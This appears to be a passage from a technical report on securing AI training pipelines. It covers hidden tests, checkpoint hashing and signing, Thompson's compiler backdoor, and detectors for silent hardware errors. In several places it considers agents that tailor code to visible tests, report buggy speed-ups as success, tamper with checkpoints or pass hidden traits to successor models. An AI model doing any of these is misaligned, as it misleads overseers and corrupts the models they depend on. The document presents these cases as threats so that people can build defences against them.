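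**Hidden tests.** An agent that can read a test can tailor its code to that test, intentionally or not. Ma and colleagues hid their reference programs and build script from the models and checked that the models had changed only the permitted parts. Repeated feedback weakens this protection. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which hidden inputs it failed could adjust its output for those inputs without fixing the bug. Drawing new random inputs for each attempt helps, as does keeping a final set on which the agent never gets feedback. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) adds a test of the kernel inside the complete software that will use it. Some hacks that succeed in an isolated test produce wrong answers or lose their apparent speed in this one.

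The agent should not set the rules for passing a check either. In Amazon's system, an agent chooses which checks to run, but the rules for passing are fixed for each release, and a person confirms every problem. Where a tolerance might be wide enough to hide a fault, the system puts a known fault into a copy of the data and passes the check only if the check detects it, so a check whose tolerance has been loosened too far fails.

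## Checkpoints and the record of how a model was made

A run can go wrong when it restarts, even if every training step is correct. Long runs restart often, and the resumed job has only what the last checkpoint contains. Between restarts, checkpoints sit on shared storage, where the agents that operate jobs can often change them.

### What a checkpoint has to hold

ByteDance saves and loads its training runs with a system called ByteCheckpoint. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) divides a checkpoint into two parts. The GPUs hold the weights and the optimizer's averages. Ordinary memory holds the random-number state, the step number, the learning-rate schedule and the state of the data loader. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a checkpoint size of about 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights. That is 12 bytes per weight: four for a 32-bit copy of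 the weight and four for each of Adam's averages, *m* and *v*. The state in ordinary memory is usually far smaller, but losing it can still change the model.

| Part | Effect if it is missing or wrong | What reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The job continues from a different model, or from a less precise copy of the right one | A stored hash, or the loss on one fixed batch before saving and after loading |
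| Optimizer averages | The first updates have the wrong size | The size of the first update after the restart |
| Step number and schedule | The learning rate jumps | The logged learning rate |
| Random-number state | Random choices differ from those of an uninterrupted run, so a later replay won't match | The next random number, compared with a recorded one |
| Data position | The job repeats or skips examples | The log of examples in each step |

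Suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero over 100,000 steps. At step 80,000 it is a fifth of the peak. A job that loses the step number and returns to the peak therefore makes updates five times too large.

Missing optimizer averages do something similar to each weight separately. If *m* and *v* both restart from zero and the next gradient is *g*, the weight moves by

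$$\eta\,\frac{(1-\beta_1)\,|g|}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)\,g^2}}=\eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}$$

If a restart loses Adam's running averages *m* and *v* but keeps the step number, the first step moves every weight by about 3.2η, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The size of the gradient cancels out, so even weights that had nearly settled move this far. In a normal step most weights move much less than η, because their gradients keep changing sign and *m* stays well below √*v*. If the step number is lost too, Adam's correction for the start of training reduces the move to η. The loss may jump and then recover, and an agent watching the run could easily put that down to the restart.

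The data loader can skip text without any sign in the loss. ByteDance's loader collects documents in a buffer until they fill the model's context window. When the job saves, the buffer contains text that the loader has read but the model hasn't trained on. If the checkpoint records only the loader's reading position, the job resumes after those documents and the model never trains on them. Each restart skips only a little text, but the fault recurs every time.

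A loss curve may not reveal that a checkpoint has accidentally mixed layers from different training steps. *LayerCheck* (2026) tests a way to reduce checkpointing overhead by saving different layers at different steps. After a failure, the system assembles a checkpoint from the latest copy of each layer, so the resumed model is a mixture that never existed during training. After three such recoveries in one run, the loss was within 0.54% of an uninterrupted run's, which is less than the ordinary noise between steps. The method therefore recovered well, but the loss gave no clear sign of the mixture. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) makes consistency across all ranks an explicit design goal. Storing the step number in every file would let the loader reject a mixed checkpoint.

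### Shards that load in the wrong place

No single rank holds all of a large model, so the ranks save it in pieces. *LLMTailor* (2026) describes a setup in which each GPU writes its own shard of the optimizer state, and on recovery each shard is loaded back onto the corresponding GPU. This works as long as the new job divides the model the same way as the old one.

A checkpoint is often loaded onto a different number of chips than it was saved from. Engineers remove broken machines, fine-tune on fewer chips than they used for pretraining, and evaluate on fewer still. Each change requires resharding, which means dividing the saved state differently. Over six months, ByteDance's platform needed resharding 1,870 times to resume pretraining, 13,080 times to move a model between stages of training, and 19,844 times for evaluations. Engineers used to write a separate script for each new case, and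 the longest ran to 3,193 lines. People like to hand this kind of tedious, specialized code to an agent.

A script that joins 12 shards in alphabetical order of file name puts shards 10 and 11 before shard 2. The shards are all the same size, so the script still builds a complete set of numbers and reports no error. If the shards contain weights, the model produces nonsense and someone notices at once.

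If they contain optimizer averages, the fault is much harder to notice. A weight whose gradients are around 10⁻⁵ may receive the *v* of a weight whose gradients are around 10⁻³. Its √*v* is then 100 times too large, and once *m* has adjusted, its updates are 100 times too small. With β₂ = 0.999, *v* needs about 9,200 steps to fall to the right level. Until then the weight barely changes, while neighbouring weights keep training and the average loss keeps falling.

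For each shard of a tensor (an array of numbers), ByteCheckpoint records the full tensor's name, where in the tensor the shard starts, and how far it extends. One global file maps these positions to bytes in storage. A new job uses this mapping to find the regions it needs, whichever files contain them, so it does not rely on file order.

Engineers can check such a mapping for errors by filling each tensor with position numbers, so that element 5,000 contains the value 5,000, then saving it under one layout and loading it under another. The value in any misplaced element is its original position. For real checkpoints, they can hash each complete tensor before and after resharding, since resharding should change the files but not the tensor's values.

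### How ByteCheckpoint checks its work

ByteDance has used ByteCheckpoint to train a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs. With that many ranks, one failed write can ruin a checkpoint, so the system counts a checkpoint as complete only after every rank confirms that it has finished. In ordinary training software, waiting for these confirmations stopped a run on about 10,000 GPUs for about 20 seconds per checkpoint. ByteCheckpoint waits in the background and logs the stage at which any rank failed.

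This reveals a missing file but not an incorrect one. To check correctness, Wan and colleagues use unit tests and compare runs before and after a restart. Their best evidence comes from a 175-billion-parameter production model on 2,080 GPUs. When the layout stayed the same, the loss matched exactly before and after resuming. The lengths of the text samples also matched, so the loader had resumed at the right place.

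The evidence for resharding is weaker. The loss curves continue smoothly after a change of layout, but the *LayerCheck* result suggests that they might do so with a faulty checkpoint too. In the tests that changed the number of model copies, the researchers also increased the batch size, which made the loss fall faster, so there was no earlier curve to compare it with. The unit tests are stronger evidence. None of these checks concerns tampering, and the paper describes no hashes or signatures on the files. ByteDance keeps all its old checkpoints, moving them to cheaper disks, so engineers can return to an earlier one when they find a fault late.

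### Replaced weights and files that run code

While a training job is running, its weights are spread over the memory of many chips. When the job restarts, it loads them all from checkpoint files, which anyone who can write to the storage can replace. On the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's working group on AI, mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by altering a checkpoint. The job restarted from it, and the finished model had poor accuracy. Maruseac adds that nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a model is malicious.

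Someone can also replace a model's files after training. If this happens between the safety evaluation and the release, the released model is not the one that was evaluated. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes a statement made about a model when training ends from the same statement made at publication, because an insider could have tampered with the model in between.

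Some checkpoint formats also allow a file to run code when it is loaded. PyTorch's original save function uses pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions with all the permissions of the training job. Recent versions of PyTorch accept only a restricted set of instructions by default, but older code and other libraries may still accept any instruction.

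A safetensors file contains no instructions. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that the file has a header of at most 100 megabytes, which lists the tensors, followed by the raw numbers. Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face, and its maintainers are working with the PyTorch team to add it to PyTorch.

Safetensors protects the machine that loads a file from malicious code, but it doesn't protect the model, because a file with altered weights is still valid. The format also holds only tensors, so the state of a data loader or a schedule has to be saved elsewhere. If a developer keeps those few kilobytes in a pickle file beside the weights, loading that file can still run malicious code.

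### Building the record

To detect a replaced file, developers need a record of what it should contain and how it was made. The record starts with a cryptographic hash of every file in the checkpoint. Hashing 840 gigabytes on one machine at a gigabyte per second would take 14 minutes, but 1,000 ranks can each hash their own shard in under a second. They should hash the data while it is still in memory, because if a file changes in storage before it is hashed, the hash will match the changed file.

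The next step links the checkpoints. For checkpoint *k*, the program computes one more hash over everything that went into it:

$$h_k = H(\text{files}_k,\ \text{code version},\ \text{configuration},\ \text{data manifest},\ h_{k-1})$$

Each hash includes the previous one, so the records form a chain. If someone alters the record of checkpoint 3 in a run with 50, *h*₃ changes, and so should the 47 hashes after it. The chain also shows which code and settings were in use between any two checkpoints. Resharding needs its own link, with the old files and the script version as inputs, or the chain breaks whenever the layout changes.

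Hashes alone protect against accidents, but they do not stop a person or agent with access to both the files and the records from replacing both together. So a separate service signs each record with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The agent that runs the job must not hold the private key, because its signature would then be no more trustworthy than its unsigned claim. The service should also take the code version and configuration from the system that launched the job, not from the job's own report.

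Signed checkpoint records help only if the loader checks them. CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible and verifying it just before it is loaded into memory. The loader verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes and stops if any differ. It should also check that this is the checkpoint the run is supposed to resume from. A checkpoint from before safety training also has a valid signature, so the loader can tell that it is the wrong one only from its place in the chain.

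A standard format now exists for part of this record. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that contains a list of every file in a model with its hash, and one signature covering the list. Verification fails if anyone changes or removes a listed file or adds a new one. Developers can sign with their own keys or certificates, or with Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates so they don't have to guard a permanent key. The software reached version 1.1 in October 2025, and Maruseac said in July 2026 that 1.2 would follow soon. NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue this way since March 2025.

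Those are finished models, though, and developers still largely have to link checkpoints themselves. The current format allows one statement per file, so a model with a long history would need tens of signature files. Version 2 is meant to combine them. An early proposal put each statement on its own line, which would have let someone delete a line. OpenSSF's contributors were still discussing the format in July.

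SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) deals with a different matter, which is how far to trust the system that writes the record. Its current version is 1.2, according to SLSA's *Tracks*. SLSA's *Build* page sets out four levels for ordinary software, where a build turns source code into a finished package. A training run can stand in for the build:

| Level | What SLSA requires | Equivalent for a training run |
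|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Checkpoints with no record |
| L1 | A record of how the build happened, possibly unsigned | A list of code version and inputs, which would reveal a job that used unmerged code by mistake |
| L2 | A hosted platform that writes and signs the record itself | The training platform signs each checkpoint, so replacing it in storage becomes visible |
| L3 | A hardened platform, where build steps cannot reach the signing key and runs cannot influence one another | Training code written by an agent has no access to the key or to other jobs |

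The record required at L1 helps with honest mistakes, but SLSA calls it trivial to forge. Where agents operate the jobs, L3 is the appropriate target. The OpenAI agents that ran commands on the company's research computers in July 2026 crossed the kind of boundary that L3 requires. SLSA version 1.2 also brought back separate levels for source code. Level 2 covers history and provenance, and level 3 covers the continuous enforcement of controls. These levels concern how a change gets into the repository, before any job loads it.

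### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the code that produced them was correct. The BLOOM checkpoints, whose copies of the normalization weights had diverged, would have passed every signature check because the faulty weights were what the program had produced. Poisoned data with a correct manifest would also pass. CoSAI likewise notes that a signature does not establish a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

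A signed record can also contain a false statement. CoSAI treats each statement as a claim by an identifiable party, whom others can stop trusting if the claim proves wrong. This is reasonable for a company but works less well for an agent, which has no reputation to lose and may be one of thousands of identical copies. That is another reason for the platform to make the statements.

The record is most useful after someone finds a fault. Maruseac describes loading such records into GUAC, an open-source tool that maps how software components depend on one another. Engineers could then mark a dataset as bad and get a list of every model trained on it. Without the records, they would have to reconstruct that list from old job logs and people's memories.

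### A backdoor with no trace in the source

Even a complete record of the source code leaves a gap, because a compiler has to translate that code into an executable, the form a computer runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a change to a compiler that shows what can happen at this step. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave it as his Turing Award lecture. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next.

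Thompson's altered compiler recognized two programs. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that Thompson knew. When it compiled a new version of the C compiler, it added both alterations to the new version. After compiling this once, Thompson could delete the alterations from the source code. The executable would still add them to each new version of the compiler, and a person who read all the source code of the compiler and the login program would find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against untrusted code.

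Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered with a test that uses a second, unrelated compiler *T*. Call the suspect compiler's executable *A* and its source code *s*. In the simplest case, where *A* is supposed to have compiled its own source, the test has two stages:

$$B_1 = T(s), \qquad B_2 = B_1(s), \qquad \text{then compare } B_2 \text{ with } A$$

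*B*₁ and *A* contain different machine code because different compilers produced them. But if *A* has no hidden alteration, both carry out the instructions in *s*, so they should translate any program in the same way, and their results should match bit for bit when each compiles *s*. If *A* does have a hidden alteration, *B*₂ will lack it and differ from *A*. *T* doesn't need to be fast, or even free of faults, as long as it contains nothing that affects this test.

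David Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tested it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. The GCC results did not match at first, and after a long search Wheeler found that the build process had copied one library from an earlier stage, although the documentation implied that it rebuilt everything. The test can therefore expose honest mistakes in the record of how a program was built, as well as attacks.

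The test works only if the compiler is deterministic, and a match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source. Wheeler warns of "pop-up" attacks, in which malicious source code appears in one version and is gone from the next. If version 2 contained the malicious code and compiled version 3, version 3 can be corrupt even though its source is clean. The safest remedy is to run the test on every release before using that release as a compiler.

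### How far models resemble compilers

A model that helps build its successor may resemble Thompson's compiler, depending on the kind of help it gives. Thompson's compiler contained a backdoor that did not appear in its source code. When an agent writes training code, any fault it introduces is in the source, where a reviewer could find it but might miss it.

Training data that a model writes is a closer match, because subliminal learning can pass on a trait that no reader would find in the text. But a compiler copies its alteration exactly every time, while Dubiński and colleagues' French backdoor was much weaker in the students than in their teacher. If each generation passed on about a quarter of a trait, roughly as in that experiment, less than 2% would remain after three generations. Models are still the worse problem in one respect, because a misaligned agent could make up for these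 losses by acting again in each generation, which a compiler can't do.

Wheeler's test does not apply directly to model training, because even two faultless runs of the same code normally produce different weights. The obvious version would have a trusted, unrelated model redo the old model's work, train a second successor from the result, and compare the two successors, but their weights would never match.

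Even if every operation were deterministic, a mismatch between the weights of two successor models would not be evidence of tampering. The C language defines what a program means, so two untampered compilers built from the same source must agree on their output. No such standard defines the correct text of 100,000 helpful answers. Two untampered models would write different answers, so their successors would train on different data and end up with different weights.

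Engineers can still compare how the two successors behave, but they need to know what to look for. If one model shows a behaviour in 1% of its answers and the other in 2%, about 2,700 answers from each will separate the two rates by three standard errors. Engineers won't find a behaviour that appears only after a trigger nobody has thought to try, however many answers they collect.

Part of Wheeler's method still applies. If developers record the old model's output as an input, like any other data, then the training program has a definite result for given inputs, and a bitwise-deterministic replay can show whether the weights match the recorded code and data. Somebody still has to inspect those inputs, as with a compiler. Developers can also apply the original test to the compilers that translate their kernels, if they have the source code and a second compiler that can build it.

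A developer worried about hidden traits can also apply the idea of an unrelated second tool by having a model with a different base write the most sensitive datasets. This removes the shared starting point that subliminal learning seems to need. Pop-up attacks also have a close parallel in training. A faulty model may write data for one successor and then be retired, while later models learn from that successor's output. The chain of records therefore has to name every model that wrote data, including retired ones.

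## Checks on a running job

A signed record shows which code and data went into a checkpoint, but not whether the job computed correctly with them. While a job runs, operators judge that mainly from a few dashboard curves. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) describes such signals as coarse, noisy, and of little help in catching or diagnosing many errors. Studies of faulty hardware have measured how much the curves fail to show, and newer tools check the computation itself.

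### Five signals

| Signal | Faults it tends to show | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Divergence, a complete stall, garbled text | Slightly slower learning, or damage to a small part of the data |
| Gradient norm | Corrupted gradients, a divisor that changes partway through a run | Many errors in the forward computation, and scaling errors present from the first step |
| Activation statistics (sizes of the values inside the model) | Values that suddenly explode in one layer | Wrong values of a normal size |
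| Throughput (tokens processed per second) | Hangs, failing chips, oversized inputs | Wrong results that take the usual time |
| Held-out evaluations | Loss of a skill that the test covers | Everything the test leaves out |

Somebody also has to look at the training curves. Jiang and colleagues report that when Bloomberg trained its language model BloombergGPT, the loss stayed flat for seven days before a developer noticed.

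Dashboards often plot averages over all ranks, which can hide a fault on one of them. Suppose that 999 ranks have a loss of 2.0 and one faulty rank has a loss of 11, about what a model would get by guessing among 60,000 tokens. The average is 2.009, well within the ordinary noise between steps, but a plot of each rank's loss would make the fault obvious. *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes measuring the spread of the ranks' losses, the spread of their gradient norms, and how closely their gradients agree in direction. Some spread is normal, because each rank reads different data.

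Throughput can expose data bugs as well as failing chips. In one case Jiang and colleagues studied, a program resized images to 1,024 pixels square instead of 224. The model processed 21 times as many pixels, so each step took much longer, but the loss and accuracy changed as they would in a working run. A fault that skips work is easier to miss because people welcome the extra speed. The input code for Pixtral, a model that reads images, once returned only the first item of each batch. An agent told to speed up a job could report the faster run from such a bug as a success, so operators should investigate unexplained speed-ups as well as slowdowns.

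Held-out evaluations test a model on material it has not trained on. They come closest to measuring what developers care about, but operators run them only occasionally, and the result can depend on which copy of the model they test. Jiang and colleagues used a small model to reproduce the BLOOM fault, in which copies of the normalization weights drifted apart. Merging the model's slices into one file raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. An evaluation of the running job would not have shown this increase, so developers should evaluate the merged file they intend to use.

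A detector could in principle learn to combine these signals. *Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) provides data for training one. The dataset has 14,227 runs of 59 programs from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and 9,845 of the runs have a deliberately inserted code fault. Each run has 26 measurements per epoch, or pass through the training data. A detector trained on these runs might not work on a large language model's training run, because the programs are small and make many passes through their data, while a large language model may see most of its data only once.

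### What real faulty machines do to a model

Silent data corruption (SDC), in which hardware returns a wrong result, accounts for a minority of silent errors. Of 88 silent errors that Jiang and colleagues collected, 12% came from hardware, 32% from users' code and 32% from training frameworks. But hardware faults are the easiest to measure, because researchers can run the same job on a healthy machine and attribute any difference to the fault.

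In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests and paired each with a healthy one. They used a compiler that fixed the order of every operation, so any two healthy machines produced exactly the same bits.

They first examined the two kinds of block that make up each layer of a language model: attention, which relates tokens to one another, and the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. After every block, they overwrote the faulty machine's results with those from a healthy machine so that errors could not spread to the next measurement. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors. The worst got 2.9% of the values wrong in the forward part of attention, and three machines got fewer than one in a billion wrong in any kind of block. The errors came in bursts, and some of the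 wrong values were hundreds of times too large.

Next, the researchers let errors spread within a training step and copied in the healthy weights only at the end of the step. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's norm, and on 12 machines it stayed below 2%. A 5.1% error turns the gradient by at most about three degrees, so each step still went in almost the right direction.

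In the last experiment, training ran without any error correction. The faulty machines' loss curves were nearly identical to the healthy machine's, but their weights moved steadily further from the healthy machine's weights. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift too. Most machines' weights drifted at similar rates, although some made errors far more often than others. An error evidently starts a divergence that training then amplifies.

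Different weights don't necessarily make a model worse. When researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on CosmosQA, a set of reading questions, the version from the healthy machine scored 90.8% and most of the versions from faulty machines scored about 90%. All but one of the faulty machines' versions gave different answers from the healthy machine's on at most about 6% of questions. Changing only the order of the training data changed 6.7% of the answers.

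The exception scored zero after its loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, too late to recover. Two other machines had earlier spikes and produced normal models. On another task, the machine that had produced the useless model produced one that scored 84.7%, compared with 83.8% for the healthy machine's model. Ma and colleagues conclude that the damage depends closely on how sharply the loss changes with the weights. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) followed up in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* by studying training stability, the region of the loss surface and model size.

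Each of these experiments used a single machine and fairly short runs. Measuring the faults also changed how often they occurred. One machine produced wrong gradients at every step when the researchers synchronized it once per step, but rarely did so when they synchronized it after every block, probably because the extra waiting left its chips less busy.

### Which faults move which signal

For *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults deliberately, because real ones occur at unpredictable times and places. They trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU and flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications.

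Only some bits mattered. A BF16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and seven bits for its digits. Flipping the sign or a digit had no noticeable effect on the final loss. But if exponent bit *j* (counting from zero) is 0, flipping it to 1 multiplies the number by

$$2^{2^j}$$

Flipping exponent bit 3 changes a value by a factor of 256, and flipping bit 4 changes it by a factor of 65,536. Flips in either bit raised the loss, and flips in higher exponent bits could produce NaN ("not a number"), which marks an invalid result.

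The effect on the dashboard depended on where the fault was. The gradient norm, normally about 2, jumped to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity, only when the fault was in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Faults in the forward pass did much less damage. One group produced enormous attention scores, so a plot of the largest score would have exposed them. In all the runs, including those with a normal loss, the weights departed from those of the fault-free run.

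An infinite gradient can also make a safeguard work against the run. When the gradient norm exceeds a threshold τ, clipping multiplies every gradient by

$$\frac{\tau}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

If the gradient norm is infinite, the clipping factor is zero, so the program discards the whole batch and Adam moves the weights using only its running average of past gradients. In a job with 1,000 ranks, one faulty rank could waste the work of all the others in that step. A dashboard should therefore plot the norm from before clipping. Turning clipping off is worse. In one run without it, Adam's average of squared gradients became infinite, so the updates fell to zero and training stopped making progress.

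The loss rose with the frequency of faults. After 1,000 steps of training the smallest model, it was 7.38 with a damaging fault in every step, compared with 4.30 without faults. It was 4.77 with a fault in one step in ten and 4.33 with a fault in one step in a hundred. A fault in one step in a thousand had no measurable effect.

Altenbernd and colleagues found that a sudden jump in the size of the weight updates was a better warning of a fault than the loss, which rose only afterwards. Their detector compares each jump with the average jump early in training, and becomes more sensitive when the gradient norm also rises. It added about 1% to the running time. In longer runs, faults roughly every 100 steps raised the largest model's final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating each flagged step brought it back to 3.26. However, the researchers switched the fault off during the repeats, whereas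 a real one might have recurred. They also chose especially damaging faults, which are easier to detect.

The most visible faults don't always do the most lasting harm. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 100,000 values at a time in 1% of the training steps of two small models. Many faults in the forward pass caused a large jump in the loss that later faded. Faults in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest change at the end.

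A model uses numbers called queries and keys to compute how much weight each token gives to every other token. The next operation turns the results into shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so a corrupted value of any size comes out as an ordinary-looking share, but for the wrong token, and the model learns from the wrong context. Activation statistics can miss this too. Xia and colleagues therefore compute the queries and keys twice. For the rest of the forward pass, they measure how much each block changes the size of the values on each rank and compare that with the median of the other ranks. These checks, together with a protection for the backward pass, slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

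### How often operators would notice

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study of production hardware, examined 23 defective GPUs. Testing before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults, and about 40% appeared after roughly a year of use. Temperatures, clock speeds and hardware error counts looked normal.

Hardware faults often looked like software bugs, and engineers sometimes spent weeks looking for a bug that didn't exist. In one case, a GPU miscounted the tokens going to different parts of a model, and the program later crashed in correct code. In another, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in runs 1 and 2, but not in runs 3 and 4, and it spiked at different steps in several later runs. A software bug would normally have recurred at the same point.

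Zheng and colleagues found that monitoring the loss and gradient norm would have caught 25% of the real faults, and standard hardware tools would have caught 30%. In a separate experiment with injected faults, monitoring the loss caught 16%, after an average of 127 steps, and monitoring the gradient norm caught 17%, after an average of 109. By then the job may have saved several corrupted checkpoints.

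Recording everything is impractical. Checking the output of every kernel slowed the job almost eightfold, while checking only the data that passed between chips added 4.3% to its running time. Heavy recording also made two defective GPUs produce fewer errors, apparently because it changed the timing of their work. Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect, so a fault that disappears under close inspection may still be there.

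### A cheap sensor and a careful verifier

The other ByteDance study, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes a system called AEGIS that avoids most of this overhead by checking in two stages. A sensor checks selected computations as they happen, and a verifier later examines the suspicious ones to confirm whether something went wrong.

One sensor uses an old method for checking matrix multiplication. To check the product *AB*, it adds up each row of the result, then computes the same sums by a shorter route:

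$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

Here **1** is a column of ones, so *B***1** contains the sums of the rows of *B*. For example,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of *AB* add up to 41 and 93. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by the column vector (11, 15) also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip returned 54 instead of 50, the second row of *AB* would add up to 97 instead of 93, revealing the error. For large matrices, the check takes far less computation than the multiplication.

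Ma and colleagues had tried checksums and found them unreliable. One difficulty is that rounding in BF16 creates mismatches even on healthy chips, which can hide a real fault. Many chips add up the products in 32-bit precision before rounding the result to BF16, and AEGIS computes its checksums from the 32-bit numbers. In tests, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for checksums of the rounded results to detect them at a similar rate.

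A second sensor compares the total gradient before and after the backward pass distributes it according to each token's attention shares. Those shares add up to 1, so the two totals must match. This comparison checks much of the attention computation at once.

A third check uses computation that the job already repeats. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and compute them again during the backward pass. The second result should match the first bit for bit, so AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the two.

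When a checksum looks suspicious, the sensor saves just enough data to repeat that part of the calculation. The verifier repeats it while the chip would otherwise be waiting for data from another chip, and reports a fault only if the bits differ, so some false positives from the sensor are acceptable. The sensor's threshold rises after a suspicious result and falls again after a quiet period.

In 35 million GPU-hours of training, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss. At that rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days, close to Google's estimate of one every week or two when it trained Gemini. The number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second as engineers removed faulty GPUs.

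The count of 18 is a minimum, because AEGIS checks only some operations and samples the checksums to save time. Other methods found one more faulty GPU, whose error lay outside the parts that AEGIS covers. Of the 18 incidents, comparing repeated work found 12, and checksums and related warnings found six. When Lei and colleagues retested eight faulty machines, AEGIS detected all eight and the manufacturer's diagnostics detected two.

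AEGIS also warns when one rank's checksum mismatch is far larger than the others', without waiting for proof. Of 21 such warnings, 11 were about GPUs that engineers later confirmed were faulty. Six were about a single GPU whose fault nobody could reproduce, and three occurred early in training, when unusual values are common.

Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of the errors they saw, because error-correcting circuits protect it. However, Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in a GPU's memory that such circuits had missed.

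AEGIS also once caught a software bug: a kernel wrote outside its own area of memory and changed a result between the two computations. But most software bugs are repeatable. A kernel with the wrong formula gives the same wrong answer both times, so the fingerprints match and AEGIS misses the bug. Catching repeatable bugs requires a rule for what correct code should do.

### Inferring rules from correct runs

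Engineers could write such rules by hand, but a large job needs many of them and the software changes constantly. TrainCheck, the tool that Jiang and colleagues present in *Training with Confidence*, infers the rules from programs that already work.

It first runs a few trusted programs, such as official examples, and records the function calls and the state of the model and optimizer. It then looks for five kinds of relation, such as two variables always being equal or one call always coming before another. A useful ordering rule is that a program must clear the old gradients before computing new ones. Another kind of relation concerns what happens during a call. For example, an optimizer step should change the weights.

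Most relations hold only under certain conditions, and finding these is the hardest part. Take the rule that would have caught the BLOOM fault. A simplified recording from two ranks might contain these pairs of weights:

| Pair | Equal? | Are the weights divided between ranks? | On different ranks? | Stored on a GPU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same normalization weights, ranks 0 and 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
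| Same attention layer, ranks 0 and 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two normalization layers, both on rank 0 | No | No | No | Yes |

TrainCheck narrows the false rule "all weights are equal" by finding conditions under which it holds. It lists what is true of the pair of weights that passes and removes anything also true of all the pairs that fail, such as being stored on a GPU. The remaining conditions are that the weights are undivided and on different ranks, so the rule becomes that undivided weights must be equal across ranks. In practice, TrainCheck also compares only the same layer at the same training step.

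TrainCheck keeps a relation, however rarely it holds, if it can find conditions that separate all the passing cases from all the failing ones. In a real recording, only about one pair in 39 was equal, so a tool that kept only relations that usually hold would have discarded the most useful rule.

TrainCheck checks the rule during a run by having each rank record a hash of its weights, so a difference of 0.00000001 in one number is enough to raise an alarm. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a small reproduction of the BLOOM fault. Clipping first went wrong in the second step, and TrainCheck reported it in the third. The alarm covered only the weights left undivided when the model was split, which pointed directly to how the optimizer treated the normalization layers. TrainCheck had derived the rule from a program with a different optimizer and number format, so the rule carried over to code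 the tool had not analyzed.

The full test used 20 real silent errors, including data-loading processes that shared a random seed, a program that failed to clear its gradients, and a faulty driver that lost data between GPUs. TrainCheck detected 18, all within one step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together found two, both in runs where the model had stopped learning entirely. Some also raised alarms throughout healthy runs, because the loss normally falls quickly at first. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in public software.

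TrainCheck missed two errors. In one, the program miscounted the total number of steps, so training stopped too early. In the other, the program corrupted a checkpoint while saving it, which TrainCheck couldn't detect because it doesn't track local variables inside functions. Comparing the saved state with the state in memory would have caught the corrupted checkpoint.

On 63 tutorial programs with no known bugs, TrainCheck's false alarm rate was below 2% when it had learned from five or six example programs, and below 5% with two or three. The rate can be much higher when the job differs from the examples. In one investigation, 48 of the 100 violations TrainCheck reported were irrelevant. More than half of those 48 were reported because the program never called a function that its model didn't use. An engineer can dismiss such alarms in groups, but someone still has to read them.

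Monitoring usually slowed training by less than 2%. The main practical limit is the choice of examples TrainCheck learns from. With two earlier runs of the same program under other settings, it caught 91% of the errors it was capable of detecting. With five tutorials chosen at random, it caught 76%, because few tutorials use specialized features. The examples also have to be correct. If an agent has broken the synchronization in an example, the copies won't be equal, and TrainCheck won't infer that they should be. Developers should therefore protect the example programs as carefully as the monitor.

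### Who owns the monitoring code

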